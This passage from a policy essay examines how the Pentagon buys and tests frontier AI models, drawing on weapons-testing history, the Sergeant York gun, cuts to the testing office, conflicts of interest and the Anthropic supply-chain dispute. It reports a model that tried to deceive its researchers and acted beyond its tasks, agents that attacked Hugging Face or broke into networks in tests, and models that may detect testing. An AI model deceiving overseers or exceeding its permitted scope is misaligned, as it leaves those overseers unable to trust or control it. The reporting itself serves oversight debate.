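The precedent is stronger on timing than on safety. GAO was concerned with maintenance and its cost, and no one needed the missing data to determine whether a C-17 could fly. Aircraft also stay in service for decades, whereas the Department replaces a model within months, so it can correct poor terms sooner if the next agreement is better. But the Air Force had the aircraft, so its mechanics could remove a part and measure it. DFARS lists reverse engineering among the alternatives to buying more rights, though a customer with only API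 access does not have the model to examine.

### The August 2025 supplement

In August 2025, a month after the awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, the Department published a supplement to its guidebook, *Intellectual Property Strategies for Artificial Intelligence Programs*. As Trope quotes it, the supplement tells any programme that will retrain models or move them between platforms to address how it will secure rights to training data, model weights and supporting documentation.

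The supplement lists objectives a programme might have, such as maintaining a system without depending on its contractor, retraining a model on new data, letting outside partners modify it, and extending it from one mission to broader ones. It also advises officials to explain why they want each right, since a company is more likely to agree to a request it understands. The supplement is more useful to an AI buyer than the DFARS definitions, if only because it mentions model weights.

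Trope's main objection is that the phrase "if the program will retrain models" does not identify who will do the retraining. It could be the developer, the Department, both together, or a rival company that the Department hires. Each would need a different licence. Developers guard their models closely, so they might decline to bid, attach restrictions, or charge a large premium for letting someone else retrain one.

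Trope gives the example of a system that a developer built for aerial reconnaissance but that the Department might, with retraining, put on an armed drone to identify targets and justify a missile launch. If the contract did not settle who controlled retraining and for what purposes, the two sides could discover their disagreement in the middle of an operation. Trope adds that control over the data a model receives raises the same problem, because new data might change the model's behaviour in ways its developer neither expected nor wanted. Leaving these questions unsettled is more serious in a prototype agreement, which contains no mandatory clauses to fall back on.

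The supplement also notes that weights determine the ability to "modify the model's behavior". Trope takes this as a sign that the Department may want enough control to escape restrictions it has agreed with a developer. The dispute with Anthropic makes that suspicion understandable, but the wording doesn't prove it, because correcting a model's tendency to invent details also modifies its behaviour.

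The passages Trope quotes from the guide contain no instruction for officials to decide, before signing, who will retrain a model. The guide could have included that instruction and still left the choice to them. The Department could fairly argue that one guide for many programmes should not make that choice, because a hospital scheduling tool and a targeting system need different answers.

Retraining a model can invalidate earlier safety tests, so it matters who does it. If the developer retrains the model, the Department needs new results from the developer or enough access to produce its own. If the Department retrains it, the developer's system card no longer describes the model, and the developer can blame the Department for any later failure. A good contract would state who may retrain the model, on what data and for which uses, and who must test the new version before soldiers use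 it.

### Are commercial terms good enough?

The commercial rules serve the sensible purpose of encouraging companies to sell to the military. A company that risks losing control of its main product may prefer to sell only to commercial customers such as banks. According to the guidebook, companies also need a return on their intellectual property to pay for the next product. Developers spent their own money on their base models, and the Department gets the benefit for a small fraction of the cost.

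Commercial terms are also faster to agree on, because the seller's usual licence is ready to sign. A specially negotiated one can take months, and by then a better model may be on sale. An official trying to meet Hegseth's 30-day goal has little reason to open a long negotiation over training records.

In 2019, after Google had declined further work on Project Maven, the head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit said that 60 companies had applied for its latest AI project. But few companies can train a frontier model, and the Department might lose far more if one of four applicants objected to its terms than if one of 60 did.

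The argument against relying on commercial terms is that they reflect what ordinary customers ask for. Customers who can judge a product press sellers for what they need, and the usual licence comes to reflect it. But most customers can't judge the safety of a frontier model and don't know which records to request. Their needs also differ from the Pentagon's. A marketing firm, for example, has no reason to ask how a model handles false intelligence reports. A rule that gives the Pentagon what the public normally receives therefore gives it the terms obtained by customers with less at stake.

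Under DFARS, officials need not accept the usual licence if it does not meet users' needs. The usual licence is probably adequate for a model used for travel orders. A programme office that wants to use a model for targeting could state in writing that it needs error rates on military documents, notice of every version change and permission to attack the safeguards in tests. The developer could still refuse, but the office would know before signing that it could not get the evidence it needed.

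The case for commercial terms is also much stronger for weights than for test results. A developer risks losing its most valuable asset if it hands over its weights, but it gives away very little by reporting how often one version misread 3,000 military documents. The Department could accept the usual licence for the weights and still pay for specified tests, with unlimited rights in the results. It would then have a full record of those tests and could share it freely, although the seller would still have tested its own product.

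## How weapons testing was separated from contractors

Congress faced a version of this problem in the early 1980s. The companies that built weapons, and the officials whose careers depended on those weapons, heavily influenced the testing and what lawmakers heard about the results. In 1983 Congress created an independent overseer, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which also refers to the Director's office).

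A test's independence depends on who designs it, who runs it, who reports the results and who receives the report. A test of a new gun against drones isn't independent if the manufacturer chose drones that fly slowly in straight lines, even if soldiers fire the gun and none of the manufacturer's staff are present. The test is also of little use to Congress if the officer in charge of buying the gun writes the summary and leaves out the misses. That officer may want the gun to succeed almost as much as the manufacturer does, so testers need to be independent of both the buying office and the manufacturer.

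A contractor's developmental tests mostly check under controlled conditions whether a weapon meets the contract's technical specifications, and they help engineers find faults. Operational testing is meant to show whether troops can fight with the weapon. Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". Roughly, a weapon is effective if it does its job and suitable if a unit can keep it working.

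### The Sergeant York gun and the 1983 law

Accounts of DOT&E's origins differ on which weapon mattered most. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from a group that campaigns against government waste, starts with the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. GAO studied the second weapon on POGO's list, the Sergeant York, in much more detail.

The Sergeant York was an air-defence gun with two radar-directed 40-millimetre cannons, meant to protect front-line troops from helicopters and other aircraft. The Army planned to buy 614 of them for about $4 billion. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the Army hoped to field the gun quickly by doing less testing than usual before production and minimizing government supervision. Its 1981 contract with Ford Aerospace included three options to buy guns at fixed prices, each due on a calendar date whether or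 not the gun had been shown to work.

When Ford delivered a prototype unfit for testing, the Army abandoned its own plans to test the Sergeant York gun's reliability. In January 1983, GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* reported that Ford and the Army's project manager were jointly directing some of the reliability tests. Army agencies independent of the project manager would normally have done that work.

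That June, a Senate committee held a hearing on a bill to create the Director. Conahan (1983), in *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation*, gave GAO's view that "enormous pressures" to start production led officials to discount test results. In 1982, for example, the Navy's test force recommended against approving the F/A-18 aircraft for service in an attack role, partly because of its short range. The Navy recommended full production anyway, saying it had fixed the problems or would fix them.

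Some bad results never reached Congress. The Army's test agency had found that electronic noise could disrupt the Sergeant York, but the data sheet lawmakers received did not mention this. The sheet on the Tomahawk cruise missile overstated its accuracy and omitted the number of test flights and failures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card also omits some trial counts.

Senator William Roth argued at the hearing that contractors and Pentagon officials both want to reach production quickly, the officials because their reputations are at stake. He accepted that this desire for speed has benefits, provided someone independent checks what the weapon can do (reprinted in Acquisition Talk, *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested*, 2019). The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the new office, and the law took effect in September 1983.

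The Sergeant York was an early example of the office's influence. In tests that finished in 1985, the gun met or exceeded 141 of the 163 contract specifications tested (87 per cent). The Army also ran the first operational test in a realistic battlefield setting and concluded that the gun was significantly better than the weapon it would replace, despite some shortcomings. The Director judged it only marginally better than other available weapons, ineffective at air defence, and too often out of action to be suitable. The defense secretary accepted the Director's evaluation and cancelled the programme in August 1985, after the Army had received 64 guns.

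The Army and the Director disagreed about what the tests showed, so a second assessment by someone outside the Army was valuable even though the Army had run the operational test. Ford's warranty required it to correct defects that kept the gun from meeting its specifications, at no extra cost to the government, but did not guarantee the gun's performance in battle. A frontier AI contract that made a developer liable only for its published test scores would likewise not guarantee the model's performance in actual use.

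### The Bradley and live-fire testing

Conahan noted that the data sheet for the Bradley Fighting Vehicle, which carries infantry into battle, left out deficiencies in the vehicle's armour and a lack of space for troops. POGO says that unrealistic tests of whether the Bradley could survive an attack led Congress to pass a live-fire testing law in 1986.

The law, now section 4172 of the U.S. Code, requires testers to fire at a vehicle with the weapons it would likely face in combat. The vehicle must be "configured for combat", meaning it carries the fuel, ammunition and other dangerous materials it would normally have on board. An empty vehicle might survive a hit that would blow up a loaded one. The tests must come early enough for engineers to correct the design. The defense secretary can waive the tests if they would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must certify this to Congress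 and explain what the Department will do instead.

The new office did not fix testing at once. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) found that the office's oversight of tests on six weapons was methodologically inadequate. But GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) reviewed 13 cases and concluded that the office's oversight had made realistic and thorough tests more likely.

### The safeguards in today's law

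The president appoints the Director, who must be a civilian, and the Senate confirms the appointment. The president can dismiss the Director but must tell Congress why. The Director is independent of the officials who buy weapons, can speak to the defense secretary without anyone's approval, and can send observers to operational tests.

For a major programme, section 4171 also requires the Director to approve the test plan in writing before operational testing starts. Afterwards, the Director reports whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable. Congress must receive the report exactly as the defense secretary received it, though the secretary may attach comments. The Department can't make a final decision to begin full production until Congress has the report.

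Employees of a major weapon's contractor may not take part in its operational test, except in roles the Department plans for them to have in combat, such as maintenance. A company that helped develop a system also may not help set the criteria for evaluating it. The table compares these rules with the Astra card.

| | Operational test of a major weapon | GPT-6 Astra system card |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs the tests? | Military testers, with the Director's approval | Mostly OpenAI |
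| Who runs them? | Military testers and typical users | Mostly OpenAI, with some outside testers |
| Who judges the results? | The military service and, separately, the Director | Mostly OpenAI, partly with its own models |
| Who gets the report? | The defense secretary and Congress, in identical form | The public, in the form OpenAI chooses |

The people who test weapons and oversee the tests don't work for the manufacturer, but they aren't completely independent. The military services run most of the tests on weapons they want to buy, and the money for testing comes from the budget of the programme being tested. The Director works for the Department, and the president can remove a Director who causes too much trouble.

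### The cuts of May 2025

The Pentagon's testing office had 82 civilian and 12 military staff, 94 in total, before Hegseth reorganised it, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He cut it to 30 civilian and 15 military staff in a memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He also ended its contractors' work within seven days.

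The contractors may have been the bigger loss. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* puts their number between 100 and 200. Many worked for nonprofit research centres such as the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which supplied technical expertise the office lacked. Their contracts also explain why Hegseth expected cuts to an office with so few employees to save more than $300 million a year.

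Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed weapons delivery. The Department added that the change would return the office to the oversight role Congress had intended and place more trust in the military services.

Some people with long experience of the office partly agreed. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, valued its work but said that its scope had grown over the years and that scaling it back might make sense. A former senior defence official told Defense One (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*) that the cuts were unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services do the testing themselves. The official would have worried more about a change in testing standards.

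William LaPlante, who oversaw weapons purchases under President Biden, replied that the services' test agencies may lack the influence to get problems fixed. He said the Director's annual report holds programmes accountable because Congress and the press read it. The Sergeant York supports his argument, since the Army had tested the gun and was still willing to keep it.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing of the 173 programmes on its 2025 list. Staff who assess individual programmes said they had been given more programmes, programmes in fields they didn't know, or both. The gaps in expertise included electronic warfare. The staff warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls".

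GAO counted the office's authorised civilian posts, whether filled or not, and found that they fell from 126 to 30 before rising to 45 by January 2026. The list of programmes also shrank, from 265 in fiscal year 2024, but by a smaller proportion, so the office went from about two programmes per civilian post to almost four. GAO did not attribute the shorter list to the cuts alone, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended.

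The warnings about faulty weapons reaching troops come from the office's own staff, who have an interest in a larger office, and GAO did not identify a case where this had happened. The disruption to data access is easier to establish. IDA managed the Department's raw test data, and when its contract work stopped, the office's staff had trouble getting the data for about two months.

Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reorganisation also eliminated the directorate that handled emerging technologies. This leaves the office poorly prepared if it has to judge tests of frontier models. In December 2025 Congress told the defense secretary to request enough money for the Director's duties and authorised the Director to hire research centres such as IDA.

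The public has also lost access to the office's findings. Its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026, according to an August letter from members of Congress that Sen. Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) published. The law requires the Director to give Congress an unclassified version but does not expressly require anyone to post it online, though the letter argues that Congress always intended the public to have it.

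### Do these rules reach a frontier model?

The rules that separate weapons testing from contractors mostly don't apply to AI models, at least when the Department buys a model as a service or under a prototype agreement. The strictest rules in section 4171 apply to a "major defense acquisition program" that is buying a major weapon system, and a chat portal isn't a weapon. Programmes usually count as major because of their cost, and the Department had obligated only about $2 million when it signed each of the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

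The law also puts its main checkpoint between a small first batch and full production, but a model has no such stage. Once a model runs on a government server, the Department can offer it to everyone at almost no extra cost per person. GenAI.mil opened to more than 3 million people in December 2025 without any equivalent of a first batch.

The Director can extend some of the rules to a programme by designating it as major. If GenAI.mil were designated, its test plans would need written approval and Congress would receive the unaltered report. The ban on the contractor's employees and the requirement to finish initial operational testing before full production would still not apply, because they cover only weapon systems. But if a model were inside a major weapon, testers would have to examine the whole weapon, including its key components.

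Even these powers would not give the Director access to a developer's files, because section 139 covers records and data "in the Department of Defense". If OpenAI keeps its training records and the Department never ordered copies, the Director has no more right to them than the office that signed the contract.

Congress has recently loosened the rules for software. Section 218 of the 2026 defence policy act, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, creates an alternative route for programmes "relating to software and covered hardware" that began on or after 18 December 2025. These programmes are exempt from initial operational testing, and the Director may not insist on approving their test plans in advance.

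In return, the services must collect test data continuously, the government must own the raw data, and the Director gets unrestricted access to the data the services hold. The services must also be able to check industry data independently, "if needed". Continuous collection suits a product that changes often much better than one large test before production does. But the Director can no longer stop a bad test before it happens, and the words "if needed" could let the services accept the developer's figures unchecked.

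It is also unclear who would do this work for GenAI.mil. Section 218 assigns it to the military department concerned, such as the Army or the Navy, but CDAO, now the Super Intelligence Office, is not part of any military department. The exemption does not automatically cover the 2025 awards, which are too old. The classified-network agreements of May 2026 are recent enough to be covered, if they count as acquisition programmes at all.

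GAO's report describes a similar gap in weapons testing. Staff at the testing office feared that the military services could avoid operational tests by using a fast route called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more.

### How far the comparison with weapons holds

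The case for testing frontier models the way the military tests weapons starts from the premise that sellers and buying offices both want the product in use. This is at least as true of AI as of weapons. Roth described officials whose reputations depend on a weapon, and his description would also fit an official whose performance depends on deploying a new model within 30 days.

It also assumes that a seller's tests can't establish whether a product works in the field. The Sergeant York met 87 per cent of its specifications but still could not do its job. Likewise, the Astra card can't establish whether Astra works in the field for the intelligence unit.

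A weapons test stays useful for years because the weapon troops receive closely resembles the one testers examined. This is largely untrue of AI models. Testing the Sergeant York against its specifications took six months. If testers had spent that long on Claude Fable 5, two successors would have been on sale before they finished.

The live-fire law offers a partial answer by requiring new tests when an upgrade is likely to significantly affect a vehicle's survivability. Engineers can usually tell that thinner armour matters, but the side effects of retraining a model are harder to foresee. The Department would therefore need tests it could rerun on every version within days, with longer tests for the most dangerous uses.

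Testers also need a mission to test against. The Sergeant York had to protect troops from aircraft, so the Director could say that it failed. A general-purpose model has no single mission, so calling one "effective and suitable for combat" would mean very little. Testers could instead evaluate each use against its own mission. The intelligence unit, for example, could test whether analysts using Astra find more real targets and report fewer false ones than analysts without it. The Department would then approve a specific version for that use.

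Realistic tests are difficult to create for both weapons and AI models. In 1983 Conahan reported that the military's simulators covered 61 per cent of the enemy's surface-to-air missile radars and none of its airborne jammers, which block radar and radio signals. Testers of a frontier model have the same trouble imitating reports planted by an enemy, and the model, unlike a gun, may detect that it is being tested.

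The argument from weapons testing also depends on testing being worth the delay. The Army deferred tests of the Sergeant York to field it in six and a half years, but by the time the program was cancelled, it expected to need ten. GAO could not say how much of the delay came from the lack of testing and how much from technical problems. Seven other major Army systems, bought in the usual way, had averaged 12 years, so the shortcut may have saved some time. Delay is a bigger problem for an AI model, because a three-month test could take up most of its useful life.

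Military testers can usually operate a weapon without the manufacturer. But when an AI model runs on its developer's servers, testers may need the developer to switch off safeguards, supply logs or keep an old version running. A strict ban on contractor staff taking part in tests would therefore make some of the most informative ones impossible.

Under the weapons law, contractor employees may take part in a test if they will support the system in combat. OpenAI engineers with security clearances could have a similar role, setting up the model and explaining logs while government testers chose the tasks, scored the answers and wrote the report.

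## Conflicts of interest on both sides of the contract

Government testers would need to keep OpenAI's engineers away from the scoring because the engineers have a conflict of interest, meaning that they stand to gain from a biased judgment. Even honest people can have such a conflict. A football league replaces a referee whose daughter plays for one of the teams, even if he would make every decision correctly, because outsiders can't tell whether his close calls are fair. Safety testing also involves many close calls, such as which tests to run, whether a half-wrong summary counts as a failure, and whether a strange result means that the model or the test is faulty.

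### Why a developer's evidence may lean towards good news

The argument for expecting bias has four steps:

1. A developer gains if the Department buys its model.
2. The developer chooses most of the tests and decides which results to publish.
3. The Department can't readily check the results.
4. The developer's evidence is therefore likely to make the model look safer than it is.

A developer can have much more at stake with the Pentagon than its 2025 award. After the government cut Anthropic off in early 2026, the company estimated that the full ban would reduce its revenue that year by billions of dollars, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence contractors began to reconsider their use of Claude, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the ban. Anthropic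 had reason to give the court a large figure, and the ban went well beyond a lost sale, but good relations with the Pentagon are probably still worth far more to a developer than $200 million.

Publishing only some results can mislead readers even if every published number is accurate. In the earlier example, an unsafe model passes a strict test 30 per cent of the time, and a pass raises a buyer's confidence that the model is safe from 80 to about 93 per cent. If the developer runs four independent tests like this and publishes only the best result, an unsafe model has a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of getting a favourable report. A buyer who knows this should be only about 84 per cent confident after reading one. A team can introduce a similar bias unintentionally if it checks bad results for mistakes more carefully than good ones.

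The Department can check more of the third step than its public statements suggest. In a declaration to the district court, Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said that the Department and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it. The tests use prompts that imitate real work and compare the model's behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise them. The government did not dispute this account and relied on it in its defence. The Department therefore had some evidence of its own about Claude, but it also argued in the same case that AI models are opaque and that a developer could hide changes in them, which implies that its tests might miss something important.

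Reputation and legal liability both limit how far a developer can slant its safety evidence, though reputation matters less on classified networks. California bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and under the federal False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes false claims for government money can owe three times the government's losses. These laws make it dangerous to invent a test result, but it would be much harder to win a case against a developer that ran an easy test and reported the score accurately.

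Developers also sometimes act on bad results to their own disadvantage. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October. In internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and acted beyond the scope of its tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

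OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against the fourth step. The model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, so holding it back meant giving up something valuable. If OpenAI settled every close call in favor of sales, it would have found a reason to launch. However, it had released three other GPT-6 models that month, so its customers still had something new to buy, and another public failure after the attack on Hugging Face would have been damaging. OpenAI also sets its own bar for release, and outsiders don't know how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell below it or how narrowly the models on sale cleared it.

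Some bias is likely, but it probably affects borderline choices more than plain facts. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" was defensible but too reassuring, and similar statements are likely.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment measured how much a conflict of interest can distort this kind of report, and what happens when the conflict is reduced. Industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported illegal emissions risked losing a client.

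The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

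Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. For particulate matter, which includes soot and dust, they reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation in the measurements. The improvement in reporting held when Duflo and colleagues compared reports by the same auditor under both systems, which suggests that the old system produced false reports mainly because of whom the auditors worked for.

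The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting plants choose and pay their auditors, because the same treatment included repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses. An auditor who expects someone to repeat the measurement has a reason to be accurate no matter who pays. Repeating a measurement is also much easier for pollution, because an engineer can put a second probe in the same chimney, while no instrument reliably detects a hidden objective in a language model.

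Developers' reports also start from a better position than the Gujarat audits did, because OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra contains many embarrassing results, whereas the auditors hid most violations. But the Pentagon's situation is worse in another way, since a developer does most of its own testing, while the Gujarat auditors worked for separate firms with their own reputations to protect.

### The developer as adviser

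Under the prototype agreements, the developers advise the Department as well as sell to it. All four companies forecast the risks of their own future models for the Department, and under its agreement Google also informs the Department's strategy on frontier AI. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. Khlaaf called it a "subversion of democratic processes" to let AI companies settle questions of risk that lives depend on.

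Khlaaf also objected that developers have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts, and that they tend to stress risks it helps them to emphasise, such as an AI arms race or a threat to human existence. Talk of an arms race, for example, gives the Pentagon a reason to buy faster. Khlaaf doubted whether companies were fit to help build the guardrails when their models had recently broken into other organisations' networks during tests.

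One argument for relying on developers is that they know the most. Only they have seen the next model during training, and an outsider who forecast its risks without access would mostly be guessing. Similar reasoning appears in the contracts, which describe developers as having a clear view of the "next wave" of developments and state that their forecasts can help the Department avoid surprises. Khlaaf could cite the break-ins only because the companies themselves disclosed them.

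The Department should ask the developers what they expect, but knowing the most about a model doesn't guarantee a good forecast. OpenAI had better access to its agents than anyone and still didn't know that they were attacking Hugging Face. Khlaaf's claim that the forecasts are skewed is plausible but hard to prove from their topics alone, since many researchers with nothing to sell also worry about arms races and human extinction.

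The bias would do the most harm by skewing which risks the government studies. If a developer's forecast focuses on future models that might design weapons, a small government office might spend its time on those and never measure how often the current model invents details in intelligence summaries. The Department can use the forecast as one source of ideas and still choose its own tests. If it also relies on the forecast to decide which risks are acceptable, Khlaaf's objection is much harder to answer.

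### Do the conflict rules reach prototype agreements?

In ordinary federal contracting, officials must look for organisational conflicts of interest. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's usual examples include a company that evaluates its own products for the government and one that helps write the requirements for a contract it then hopes to win. Officials must avoid, neutralise or reduce any significant conflict before awarding the contract. A developer that advises on AI strategy, forecasts the risks of its own models and sells those models would be an obvious candidate for this review.

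These rules do not automatically apply to a prototype agreement, because it falls outside the Regulation. The negotiators could have written equivalent terms into the 2025 agreements, but none of the published passages contains them. The prototype statute does apply the procurement integrity law, which protects confidential bids and restricts job talks between officials and bidders, but does not stop a developer from assessing its own model. If the ordinary rules apply to a later production contract, the developer may already have spent two years advising the Department on what it needs.

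Some technology executives have also joined the military part time. In June 2025, the month of OpenAI's award, the Army commissioned four of them as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer. They advise the Army in a unit called Detachment 201.

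A criminal conflict-of-interest law, 18 U.S.C. § 208, generally bars executive branch officials from taking part in government matters that would affect their own finances or their employer's. It covers reserve officers on active duty and applies whatever the type of contract, so it would stop such an officer from advising on a prototype agreement with his or her own company.

It covers broad advice much less well. An officer who urges the Army to adopt AI faster may help every AI company, including the one that pays the officer's civilian salary, without working on any particular contract. The arrangement does give the Army experienced people it would struggle to hire at government pay, and their advice may well be right. But an officer who owns shares in an AI company has a financial reason not to say that a model isn't ready, and other officers can't easily tell whether that affected the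 advice.

### What the buyer is rewarded for

A buyer that wanted to know about a model's faults could correct much of a seller's bias, but Pentagon officials have some reasons not to want to know. If a test finds a serious fault in the third week, the official responsible may miss the 30-day goal for new models, and everyone will know why. Without the test, the fault may not appear for a year, perhaps in another command, after the official has moved to a new job. Even an official who doesn't want an unsafe model can respond to these incentives by putting off a test.

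Officials also have good reason to dislike refusals. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some staff prompts. A public health agency has to ask about dangerous diseases, so a model that won't discuss them suits it poorly. The district court found no sign of bad intent, and Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem.

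But users notice refusals immediately and may never notice an invented detail in a summary, so their complaints will push developers to reduce refusals more than errors. A developer can please the Pentagon by making its model more compliant, even if the model's reliability stays the same or gets worse.

The regulator in Gujarat cooperated in an experiment that made the reports it received less favourable to industry. A Pentagon official who reads a developer's safety report, by contrast, may want it to be favourable almost as much as the developer does. Removing the developer's influence over the tests would help less if the results went only to people who needed the model to be approved.

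### The dispute with Anthropic

The Anthropic dispute is a hard case because the developer volunteered bad news about its product but also wanted to restrict what the customer could do with it. In autumn 2025, the Department and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

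Part of the reason was that Anthropic, according to the district court, believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. In January its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to under secretary Emil Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic said it was not second-guessing how the Department conducts operations.

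Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and it said that dropping its limits would contradict its deeply held values. The Department could test the claim that Claude makes too many mistakes to control a weapon, but whether surveillance law is too weak is a political question, and Pentagon officials have a fair case that a supplier shouldn't settle it. Anthropic put both concerns into the same contract terms, which made it easier for the Department to treat the technical warning as a political demand.

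Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic three days to accept the Department's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

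**The Department's case.** The Department says it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a company having a say in military operations. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told officials that officials would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to depend on a phone call to a supplier during an attack. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to another software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

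The Department's strongest argument was that Anthropic could secretly build its moral and policy views into the next version of Claude, and that the Department might not be able to detect the change. Soldiers could die if a commander relied on that version in battle and it held back.

Anthropic replied that it could not change or shut down a model once the Department had installed it. Claude does not update itself, so the Department would have to test and install a new model. Amodei had also told the Department that Anthropic did not object to the operation in question, and he had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. The same two limits had applied for years, during which the Department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after an 18-month review.

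### What the courts decided

Hegseth relied on two supply chain laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. The main decisions so far are:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Blocked the government's measures while the case continued |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the other law |
| 27 August | District court, California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims |
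| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the other law, two to one |

The March injunction restored the status quo from before the bans but left the Department free to stop buying Claude. The government appealed, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In April the D.C. Circuit weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

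In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no fair chance to respond. The government's whole rationale came from a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its only remaining claim was that it couldn't trust Anthropic.

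The judge doubted that the fear of sabotage was genuine. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model in several sensitive areas. Neither the email nor those discussions fit well with a belief that the company might sabotage its software, although an agency can distrust a supplier and still want its best product.

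Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the contract allowed, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority found "ample support" for the Department's view that Claude presented a national security risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

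The two judges in the majority had signalled this view at the hearing in May. Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and might not work as the government wanted, while Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit in October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the law when Congress's own words point to different threats. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive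 since 2018.

If a developer can hide a change in a model from military testers, as the Department argues, so can OpenAI, Google and xAI. These companies may not want to restrict the military, but they could still damage a model through carelessness, and a foreign agent on their staff could do so deliberately. The Department responded to its doubts about Anthropic by switching to companies it trusts more. That may well reduce the risk of deliberate interference by a supplier, but it doesn't help the Department find hidden faults.

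### Will developers still report weaknesses?

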